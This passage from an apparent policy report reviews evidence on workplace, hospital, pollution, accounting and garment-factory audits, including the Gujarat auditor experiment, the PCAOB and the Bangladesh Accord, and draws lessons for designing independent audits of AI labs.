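Most research on workplace inspections is less encouraging about threats. For *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened nearly 12,000 search results and kept 43 studies. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties are effective, and weaker evidence that the threat of inspection alone is. The evidence on inspections without penalties was also weaker, and it pointed to no effect.

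This supports Apollo's view that there is not much point in audits whose findings lead to no action. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the penalty itself. Inspectors penalise the workplaces where they find something wrong, which have the most to improve. A company that passes has little to fix, so its injury rate would hardly change even if the inspector had been just as persuasive. To isolate the effect of the penalty, a regulator would have to let some violators off at random, which few would agree to do. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues reviewed the same field in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* and called urgently for randomised trials.

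Tompa and colleagues also covered research only up to June 2013, before Johnson's study. The two sets of findings may be compatible. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces a year, and a manager may never think about such a remote risk until a nearby competitor appears in the newspaper. Thornton and colleagues similarly found that news of other firms' penalties mostly served as a reminder. Tompa suggested in EHS Today that regulators should actively communicate the consequences of breaking the rules and perhaps make it easy for the public to find out who had broken them.

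Labs under a compulsory audit law wouldn't need a reminder that audits exist, though they might still need one that a lab can fail.

### Hospitals during a visit and afterwards

American hospitals must pass an outside inspection to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. About three-quarters of them pay a private accreditor to inspect them, usually the Joint Commission, and state agencies inspect the rest. The Joint Commission's surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Losing Medicare payments would hurt most hospitals much more than an OSHA fine hurts most factories.

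*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during a survey week with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, using data from 2008 to 2012. The two groups were similar in age, sex and reason for admission. Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks.

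After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated that mortality fell by 0.12 percentage points during survey weeks. That is about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in those weeks, though the confidence interval runs from almost none to nearly twice as many. To check whether the fall was due to chance, they assigned random survey dates to the hospitals 1,000 times, and the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell further, from 6.41% to 5.93%. Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers estimated 3,600 fewer deaths if those hospitals could keep up that standard all year.

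The improvement ended with the visit, and it didn't come from the things surveyors concentrate on. Rates of a common hospital infection and the standard indicators of patient safety didn't change. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers' best guess is that doctors and nurses were more alert because someone was watching. Barnett compared them to drivers who slow down when they see a police car, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

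Fewer patients died while the surveyors were in the building than in the three weeks before they arrived. This suggests that staff didn't neglect patients to get the paperwork in order, which Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory might lead one to expect them to do. It also suggests that a possible visit is less effective than a real one, since the hospitals knew throughout those three weeks that surveyors could come at any time. The study doesn't show what care would have been like if surveyors never came, so the threat of a visit may still have done some good.

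If hospitals improve only during an inspection visit, accreditation should make little difference over a whole year. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected, using 4.2 million admissions.

| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
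| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 surgical procedures | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical procedures | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the researchers' standard, and each favored a different group of hospitals. Hospitals that used the Joint Commission also did no better than those that used one of its smaller competitors.

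Both groups of hospitals had outside checks, so this result doesn't show that such checks don't work. State inspectors came more often, about once a year. The two groups of hospitals were also very different. About 93% of the state-inspected ones had fewer than 100 beds and most were rural, so the comparison needed large statistical adjustments. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that a private accreditor chosen and paid by the hospital has no clear advantage for patients over a government inspector.

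Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditors are more focused on a hospital's structures and procedures than on whether patients do well. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, replied that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is partly reasonable, but accreditors who promise safety have little basis for objecting when researchers measure deaths.

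Other studies are more favourable to accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, identified 15 studies that found accreditation improved patients' outcomes and 5 that found no benefit. But some of the 15 compared hospitals that met more of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer. A well-run hospital would probably meet more standards and lose fewer patients even if accreditation had no effect. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which followed hospitals over time, found no significant improvement in safety and a possible rise in deaths.

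Levine warned Congress about a similar mistake with OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise companies for good safety management. Members have far fewer injuries than their industries' average, but only companies with below-average injury rates can join. Suppose 100 average companies adopt the programs' methods and the methods do nothing. Two years later some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can become members. The methods will then seem to have worked, because every member adopted them and had fewer injuries afterwards. People studying voluntary AI audits could make the same mistake, since the labs that agree to an audit are likely to be those that expect to do well.

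### Repairs and vigilance

Inspections seem to have made workplaces safer for years, but made hospitals safer for only about a week. The most likely reason is that workplace inspections led to lasting physical changes, while hospital inspections changed how staff behaved during the visit. When an inspector finds a platform without a guardrail, the company has to install one, and it keeps protecting people unless someone removes it. A nurse who double-checks a dose because surveyors are on the ward has to keep choosing to do so after they leave, even when the ward is busy.

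Neither team observed this directly, and their methods may exaggerate the contrast. Levine and colleagues used yearly figures, which would not show a week of unusual care at a factory. Barnett and colleagues followed hospitals for only three weeks after a visit, so they would have missed a repair that took three months. Both kinds of change probably happen in both places.

The effect of the press releases lasted three years, but OSHA was issuing new ones throughout, so it is unclear whether nearby workplaces had made a habit of care or were still responding to the threat. Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter that the number of releases later dropped from a few dozen a month to four or five. If violations then returned, the care had depended on the threat, but Johnson's data end too early to show whether they did.

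An AI lab's equivalents of guardrails include limits on who can copy a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model), automatic records of what staff and models do on the lab's computers, and software that blocks a release until the safety tests are finished. Once an auditor gets a lab to install these, they keep working with little effort, although people do find ways around them. Other safety work depends on people paying attention, as nursing does, such as reading a model's answers for signs of something odd, following up strange results, and asking in release meetings what the tests might have missed.

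Some safeguards need both a lasting rule and continued attention. A lab can set up its software so that no model is released without a second person's approval, and that rule will last. But the second person also has to read the test results before approving, and an auditor who checks the approvals a year later can't tell from the signature whether they did.

Fixes may also last less time at a lab than in a factory. A saw fitted with a guard can stay in use for years, but labs replace their models every few months. If an auditor finds that a model gives dangerous answers and the lab trains it to stop, the fix is lost with the next model unless the lab has also changed how it trains and tests its models. An auditor who wants a lasting effect should therefore focus more on the lab's procedures and security than on the faults of any one model.

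An annual audit with the power to demand repairs could plausibly make a lab more secure for years, as a single inspection seems to have done for Californian firms. It's much less likely to keep people alert between visits. Auditors would have to visit far more often to do that, and surprise visits alone wouldn't be enough, since the hospital surveys were unannounced and care still slipped back within weeks.

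## Who hires the auditor: Indian factories and American accounting firms

Unlike government inspectors, most auditors are chosen and paid by the companies they examine. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy, because reporting bad news may lose them a client and a reputation for leniency may win them new ones. Even an honest auditor who wants to be hired again can give the client the benefit of the doubt on every close call.

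Outsiders usually have only the auditor's word for what was there, so it is hard for them to tell how far the arrangement distorts audits. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) got around this by measuring factories' pollution a few days after the auditors did in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### Pollution audits under the old system

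In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Failing an audit could be expensive, because the regulator could close a plant or have its electricity and water cut off. About 10% of the plants in the study had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the study began. The court had also tried to keep auditors independent. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

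These rules didn't produce honest audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't acting on the reports.

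Auditors reported most plants as just under the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it and only 7% above it. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same chimneys, they found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered below the limit, but the engineers' readings did not. If plants had cleaned up just enough to pass, or the government had set the limit where most plants already were, the engineers would have found the same cluster. The auditors had also reported some very clean plants as barely within the limit, presumably because making up a figure was cheaper than measuring carefully. Across all the air and water pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

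So a filthy plant was about as likely to pass as a clean one, and even a heavy penalty for failing an audit gave plants little reason to clean up. Plants still had to worry about the regulator's own inspections.

### Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors

The experiment covered all 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, that appeared to need an audit from a private firm. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

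Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, so a plant could no longer shop around or dismiss an auditor who gave it a bad report. They paid the auditors from a common pool instead of letting the plants pay. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover the real cost of the work and a small profit.

Engineers then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the chance of a re-check but not which plants the engineers would visit. In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy, though auditors may have guessed that bad results would lose them future work. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee the same.

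| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new system than at the others. The same auditors told the truth or made up numbers depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

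About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. The penalties were the same as before, but a polluting plant could now expect to be found out.

The reduction was uneven, however. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because plants that had been far over the limit came down without reaching it, and those slightly over mostly stayed where they were. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also raised the estimated reduction. Capping the highest 1% of readings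 roughly halved it.

This pattern matches the penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or disconnections. For plants more than ten times over, more than 70% were. Plants seem to have worked out which violations would be penalized and cut those. That looks much more like compliance under threat than a new norm about pollution. If labs responded to honest audits in the same way, they would fix only the problems that could get a model blocked.

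Because the changes were introduced together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy may have mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year as the plants got cleaner, then jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. Checks alone do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get work.

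The researchers estimated, very roughly, that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors too.

Gujarat adopted much of the system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the experiment, says the scheme also keeps a predetermined fee and has academics recheck the auditors' work. India's national rules of 2025 go less far. They assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing projects they have consulted on, Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators, because auditors go easy on clients they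 depend on keeping satisfied.

### Twice as many inspections, little less pollution

If an honest audit makes factories cleaner, more frequent visits from the regulator's own staff might too. The economists tested this in the same state at the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits by lot.

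The plants' compliance with the limits improved only slightly. In a 2014 working paper on the experiment, the economists reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite these plants for a violation, but no more likely to catch extreme polluters or impose costly penalties. Average pollution didn't fall significantly.

The extra visits achieved little because they were assigned at random and went mostly to plants with moderate violations, which the regulator rarely punished severely. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

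California's randomly assigned workplace inspections worked better, possibly because fixing a hazard can save an employer money. A textile mill's owner gains nothing from cleaning its waste water, so the owner needs the threat of a penalty to do it.

Random selection helped in one Gujarat experiment because it decided who did the audit, which stops a company from picking a friendly auditor. It was wasteful in the other because it decided where to look and ignored whatever the inspector already suspected. There are few enough AI labs that a regulator could have all of them audited, so what matters is where the auditor looks within a lab. A randomly assigned auditor who can follow up a suspicious training run would probably find more than one who works through a random sample of models.

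The regulator's targeting was far from perfect because it had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better measurements would have helped it choose which plants to target, but Gujarat's auditors were supplying false data at the time.

### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

American companies have paid their own auditors for much longer, and the best-known failure of that system is Enron, an energy company that hid its debts in partnerships outside its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting, so Andersen would have lost far more than the audit fee if Enron had left. Gujarat's auditors also did consulting, on a smaller scale. They advised plants on how to meet environmental rules, and they earned more from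 the average consulting job than from the average audit.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents about the company as regulators began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

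Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, but companies still pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out. A three-year limit achieved little in Gujarat, so rotation by itself might not have made much difference.

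The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Its inspectors review the files from some of a firm's audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. These inspections resemble the engineers' visits in Gujarat, but the engineers measured the factory again, while the PCAOB mainly examines the auditor's work.

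Nobody has randomly assigned accounting firms to inspection, but researchers have found some reasonable substitutes for such an experiment. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect some of these auditors but not others, because some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients whose accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Because the study compared auditors by whether the PCAOB could inspect them, the result probably reflects the threat of inspection as well as actual inspections.

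Two later studies looked for effects outside the audit firms. Inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used these differences in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) and found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was under the new regime, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020), Shroff found that companies outside the United States raised more outside funding and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors.

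These studies are less direct than the one in Gujarat, because no one knows what the companies' true accounts would have been. An auditor who warns of bankruptcy may be too cautious, and investors may trust numbers that are wrong. But all three studies, using different comparisons and outcomes, suggest that inspecting auditors improves their work even when clients still pay them.

### What the inspectors have found

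The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures below are for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), which dominate the auditing of large companies. Those up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters, and the latest from *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

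| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with a serious deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Other firms do worse. The next two largest, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiencies in about a third of their inspected audits in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports problems in about half of the inspected audits at eight mid-sized firms the year before. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they reviewed in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

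An auditor with a 20% deficiency rate has signed off some accounts without doing enough work to know whether they were right, but that doesn't mean one in five of its clients' accounts is wrong. The PCAOB (2026) says in its report on KPMG that most kinds of deficiency don't necessarily mean the client's accounts contain a serious error. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate how common deficient audits are.

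The sudden improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret. Inspectors found deficiencies in 18 of 64 Ernst & Young audits in 2024 but in only 3 of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) points out that progress usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but this one fell faster.

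Either the auditors got much better or the inspectors got easier to satisfy. Results were already improving in 2024, and the inspectors still faulted a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, which is some evidence that they hadn't simply stopped looking for problems. But Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, describes the PCAOB as a "defanged" watchdog with new leaders, a smaller budget and pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate. The deficiency rate can't show which explanation is right, because it depends on both the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspectors. In Gujarat the researchers had a second set of pollution readings. The PCAOB would need something similar, such as a separate team re-inspecting some of the same audits to the old standard.

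In June 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to overhaul its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). That year the PCAOB also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

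The PCAOB isn't shutting down, however. In November it approved a strategy up to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), and Logothetis wants a permanent inspection programme for brokerages' auditors. But auditors have reason to wonder how strict inspections will be over the next few years, and the threat of inspection depends partly on what they expect.

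### Whether reputation is enough

Some people would say these safeguards are unnecessary because an auditor's business depends on its reputation, which it will therefore protect. Andersen's collapse seems to support this view. The firm had tens of thousands of employees and nearly ninety years of history, but its clients left within months, which cost it more than any fine a regulator would be likely to impose.

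However, an auditor's reputation suffers only when its failures become public. Few outsiders could have known how Andersen audited Enron until Enron was already collapsing. A lenient auditor whose client stays in business may never be found out, and the client doesn't want to complain. Andersen was also facing a criminal charge when many of its clients left, so its collapse shows the effect of prosecution as much as the market's response to a damaged reputation.

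The other big firms saw Andersen lose its reputation and be destroyed, yet two decades later inspectors were still finding serious deficiencies in a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined. Concern for reputation may well have prevented something worse, but it didn't get the auditors to do enough work on the deficient audits. A repeat of Andersen's punishment is also less believable with only four such firms left, because a government might hesitate to destroy another one when large companies have so few alternatives.

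*What Does Reputation Buy* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors that plants in Gujarat had chosen for themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution than the engineers found, though the gap was clearly more than chance for only seven. The worst were far off, but a few were accurate, even though nearly every plant probably wanted a low reading.

Accurate auditors appear to have stayed in business by serving plants that wanted the regulator to believe their audits. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good. Plants with an auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy received 22% fewer costly penalties than plants with one at the 25th, and the difference held after the researchers accounted for the plants' earlier pollution. More accurate auditors also seemed to earn more, but there were so few of them that the difference could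 be due to chance.

So reputation rewarded honesty, but only in part of the market. A plant that polluted little could pay for a respected auditor, while a dirtier plant could buy a cheap report from another. Duflo and colleagues' evidence for this is thin, but it fits their other findings. If labs could choose their auditors freely, the most careful lab might hire the strictest auditor, and readers could infer little from its good result about the labs that hired others.

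### What proposals for AI auditors borrow

The fullest proposal for AI, by Brundage and colleagues, borrows more from American accounting than from Gujarat.

| | Gujarat experiment | American accounting since 2002 | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, by lot | Independent directors of the company | Standard terms of engagement to stop labs shopping for a lenient auditor |
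| Who pays | A common pool, at a fixed rate | The company | Left open, with alternatives to auditee-pays to be explored urgently |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineers re-measure 20% of readings | The PCAOB inspects a sample of audits | A non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB |
| Does accuracy affect pay | Yes, in the second year | No | Not among the recommendations |

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to labs, and people to wait before moving between the two. They suggest giving auditors accreditation that can be revoked, and funding public assessments of audit quality. Several of them work at organisations that test labs' models, including Apollo, so it is to their credit that they propose checks on such organisations. Lawmakers have started to write their own independence rules, for example in Illinois.

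Their eight recommended next steps don't include assigning auditors by lot or paying them from a common fund. The accounting studies suggest that a strict inspector of auditors can do some good without those changes. But the inspector would have to stay strict, and the PCAOB's last two years show how quickly a government can change such a body's leadership and budget. Assignment by lot and pooled fees are less vulnerable to political changes because they remove auditors' reason to please the client, rather than relying on an inspector to catch those who do.

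The Gujarat reforms would be awkward but possible to apply to AI. Very few organisations can audit a leading lab, and each needs time to learn how the lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Labs could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and a regulator could set the audit fee high enough to cover serious work. A fee that is too low would be a warning sign. In Gujarat, audit prices were so low that auditors had to be skipping measurements.

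Re-measurement is easiest to adapt to tests of a model's behaviour. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the auditor which ones, and compare the results. The lab would have to keep that version available, since a replacement might behave differently. A lab's governance can't be re-measured the way an engineer can re-measure a factory's pollution. Two honest auditors could interview the same staff and disagree about whether the safety team has any real influence, so paying them for agreeing might only teach each to give the answer they expect from the other.

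## Garment factories before and after the Rana Plaza collapse

Big clothing brands buy from thousands of factories they don't own, and a scandal at any one of them can damage the brand. To protect themselves, thousands of multinational companies require suppliers to follow codes of conduct on matters such as wages, child labour and safety (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*). Private firms called social auditors visit the factories to check compliance. In Bangladesh, a factory needed their reports before it could start on an order, according to The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory*. A supplier that failed an audit could therefore lose a customer.

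That threat was often weak. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* describes how brands enforced price, quantity and delivery dates through the contract but treated codes and audits separately. A factory that made cheap shirts on time could probably expect to keep its customers even if it had a blocked fire exit.

### A certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed at least 250 people. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them. Three weeks earlier the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a working-conditions standard created by Social Accountability International, a New York non-profit. The standard covered nine areas, including health and safety, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*.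 Checking the exits was therefore part of the auditors' job.

RINA replied that the factory had met the standard when its auditors visited about two months before the fire, and that conditions must have changed since then. Managers could have locked the doors as soon as the auditors left, but they are less likely to have barred the windows in those two months.

Auditors other than RINA's had also passed the factory. The German retailer KiK, its main customer, had paid for four outside audits, the last in December 2011. These had reassured KiK, the company with the most power to demand repairs. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK says that the audits continued until no fire-safety findings remained and that it placed its orders in good faith.

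The factory owners' lawyer also used the certificate in their defence, arguing that it proved they had run the factory properly, according to a news article archived by News Sniffer. Apollo worried that labs would use auditors as a legal shield in much the same way.

The later proceedings didn't settle whether the auditors had been careless. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but arson doesn't explain why workers couldn't get out. A court in Dortmund dismissed a claim against KiK in 2019 because the victims had filed it too late. The News International reported that victims' representatives complained about RINA in 2018 to the Rome office of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Such offices can only mediate and make recommendations.

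### An audit that left out the building

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, housed five clothing factories. It collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,130 people. A few months earlier, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories, Phantom Apparel, for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an association of companies that share a system for auditing suppliers. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), TÜV later said it had followed the BSCI's procedures, which didn't cover fire and building safety.

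Yet the Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' rights group, says TÜV's report described the building as of "good construction quality". A buyer who read that could reasonably have thought somebody had checked the construction. Campaigners also say the audit missed child labour, which was within its scope.

Another auditor, Bureau Veritas, had examined a different factory in the building. Victims sued both Bureau Veritas and Loblaw, a retailer that sold clothes made there, in Canada. The Ontario courts dismissed the case in 2017 and again on appeal in 2018, partly because Bureau Veritas had agreed to carry out only a limited social audit, without a structural inspection.

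An AI audit could have the same gap. If a lab hires an auditor only to test a model's answers, the auditor may have no duty to assess whether someone could steal the model. Customers who see that the lab passed may not realize this unless the report prominently states what the auditor did not examine.

### Why auditors report different things

Auditors differ even in how they report problems within their remit. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits that one of the world's largest social auditing firms carried out at 5,819 factories from 2004 to 2009, comparing audits of the same factory at different times. The firm assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending its strictest auditors to the worst factories.

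| Circumstance | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | 2% more |

Auditors who had worked longer at the firm also reported more violations, though the increase shrank with each extra year. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

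The average audit found 6.5 violations, so these effects are small. Even having the audited factory pay made much less difference than in Gujarat, perhaps because the brands usually decided which factories needed an audit and who would pay for it. In Gujarat, engineers' measurements provided an independent check on the auditors' findings. This study had no such check, so it can't show how many violations every team missed. A factory's fourth audit found 2.8 fewer violations than its first, but the study can't show whether the factory had become safer or its managers had learned what to hide.

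Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors. At an AI lab, though, a 4% loss from familiarity might be acceptable, because a new auditor needs time to understand the systems.

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

After the collapse, a group of mostly European brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding contract that let the unions take a brand to arbitration for breaking it. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports that several American retailers refused to join because of the arbitration clause and the unions' involvement. These retailers set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

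Under the Accord, brands had to make their suppliers accept inspections by independent engineers, who examined each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection. By 2017 the Accord employed more than 100 engineers and inspected each factory about every three to four months, according to *77pc RMG factories meet Accord requirements* (The Independent, Bangladesh, 2017). That is far more frequent than most of the inspections described so far.

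The Accord then published the engineers' findings and a repair plan with deadlines for each factory. Anyone can still look up a factory's progress online and see whether it is behind schedule. Owners had to make the repairs, but the brands had to ensure that the owners could afford them, as the Worker Rights Consortium's *Deal Achieved for New International Safety Accord* explains.

A factory that fell too far behind on repairs got a notice, then a warning. If it still refused to make them, every signatory had to stop buying from it. Originally, they also had to stop buying from all the owner's other factories. Losing some 200 brands at once could put an owner out of business, because they would be much harder to replace than a single customer.

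By about 2019 the Accord had cut off 133 factories, according to Just Style. Of the 1,674 it then covered, 1,068 had completed more than 90% of the repairs identified in their first inspection. Progress has been slower since. Factories had fixed, or said they had fixed, 77% of the problems found in first inspections by May 2017 and 87% by June 2026, although the list of factories and the method of calculation changed between those dates.

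The 2026 figure comes from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Engineers had found 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories, including those found on later visits, and the council had verified repairs to 81% of them. The unrepaired hazards can still be serious, since a factory that has made 90% of its repairs may have no proper fire alarm.

### What happened when factory owners joined the board

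The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh in 2020, after factory owners and the government had threatened to shut the Accord down. Unions had held half the votes in the Accord, but they have a third on the council's board, where factory owners have another third.

*Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), by the campaign groups Clean Clothes Campaign, Worker Rights Consortium and Maquila Solidarity Network, reports that the council cut off 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 5 in the first ten months of 2024. The council had also introduced an extra grace period for owners who seemed willing to cooperate.

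These groups want owners to lose their seats, and expulsions may have fallen because fewer factories deserved them. The expelled factories' export records are stronger evidence. Of 57 factories expelled by October 2024, at least 44 were still shipping clothes more than 60 days later, and 13 were shipping to brands that had promised to stop buying from them. Owners' associations were supposed to withdraw each expelled factory's customs permit within four weeks, but took more than 13 months on average.

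Inspections of boilers, which can explode, were also very late. By December 2024 the council had not completed them at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. It caught up quickly after hiring more engineers, and by June 2026 it had inspected 3,128 of 4,007 boilers. About a fifth of the inspected boilers had critical faults, and workers had spent years near some of these while the programme argued about who should inspect them.

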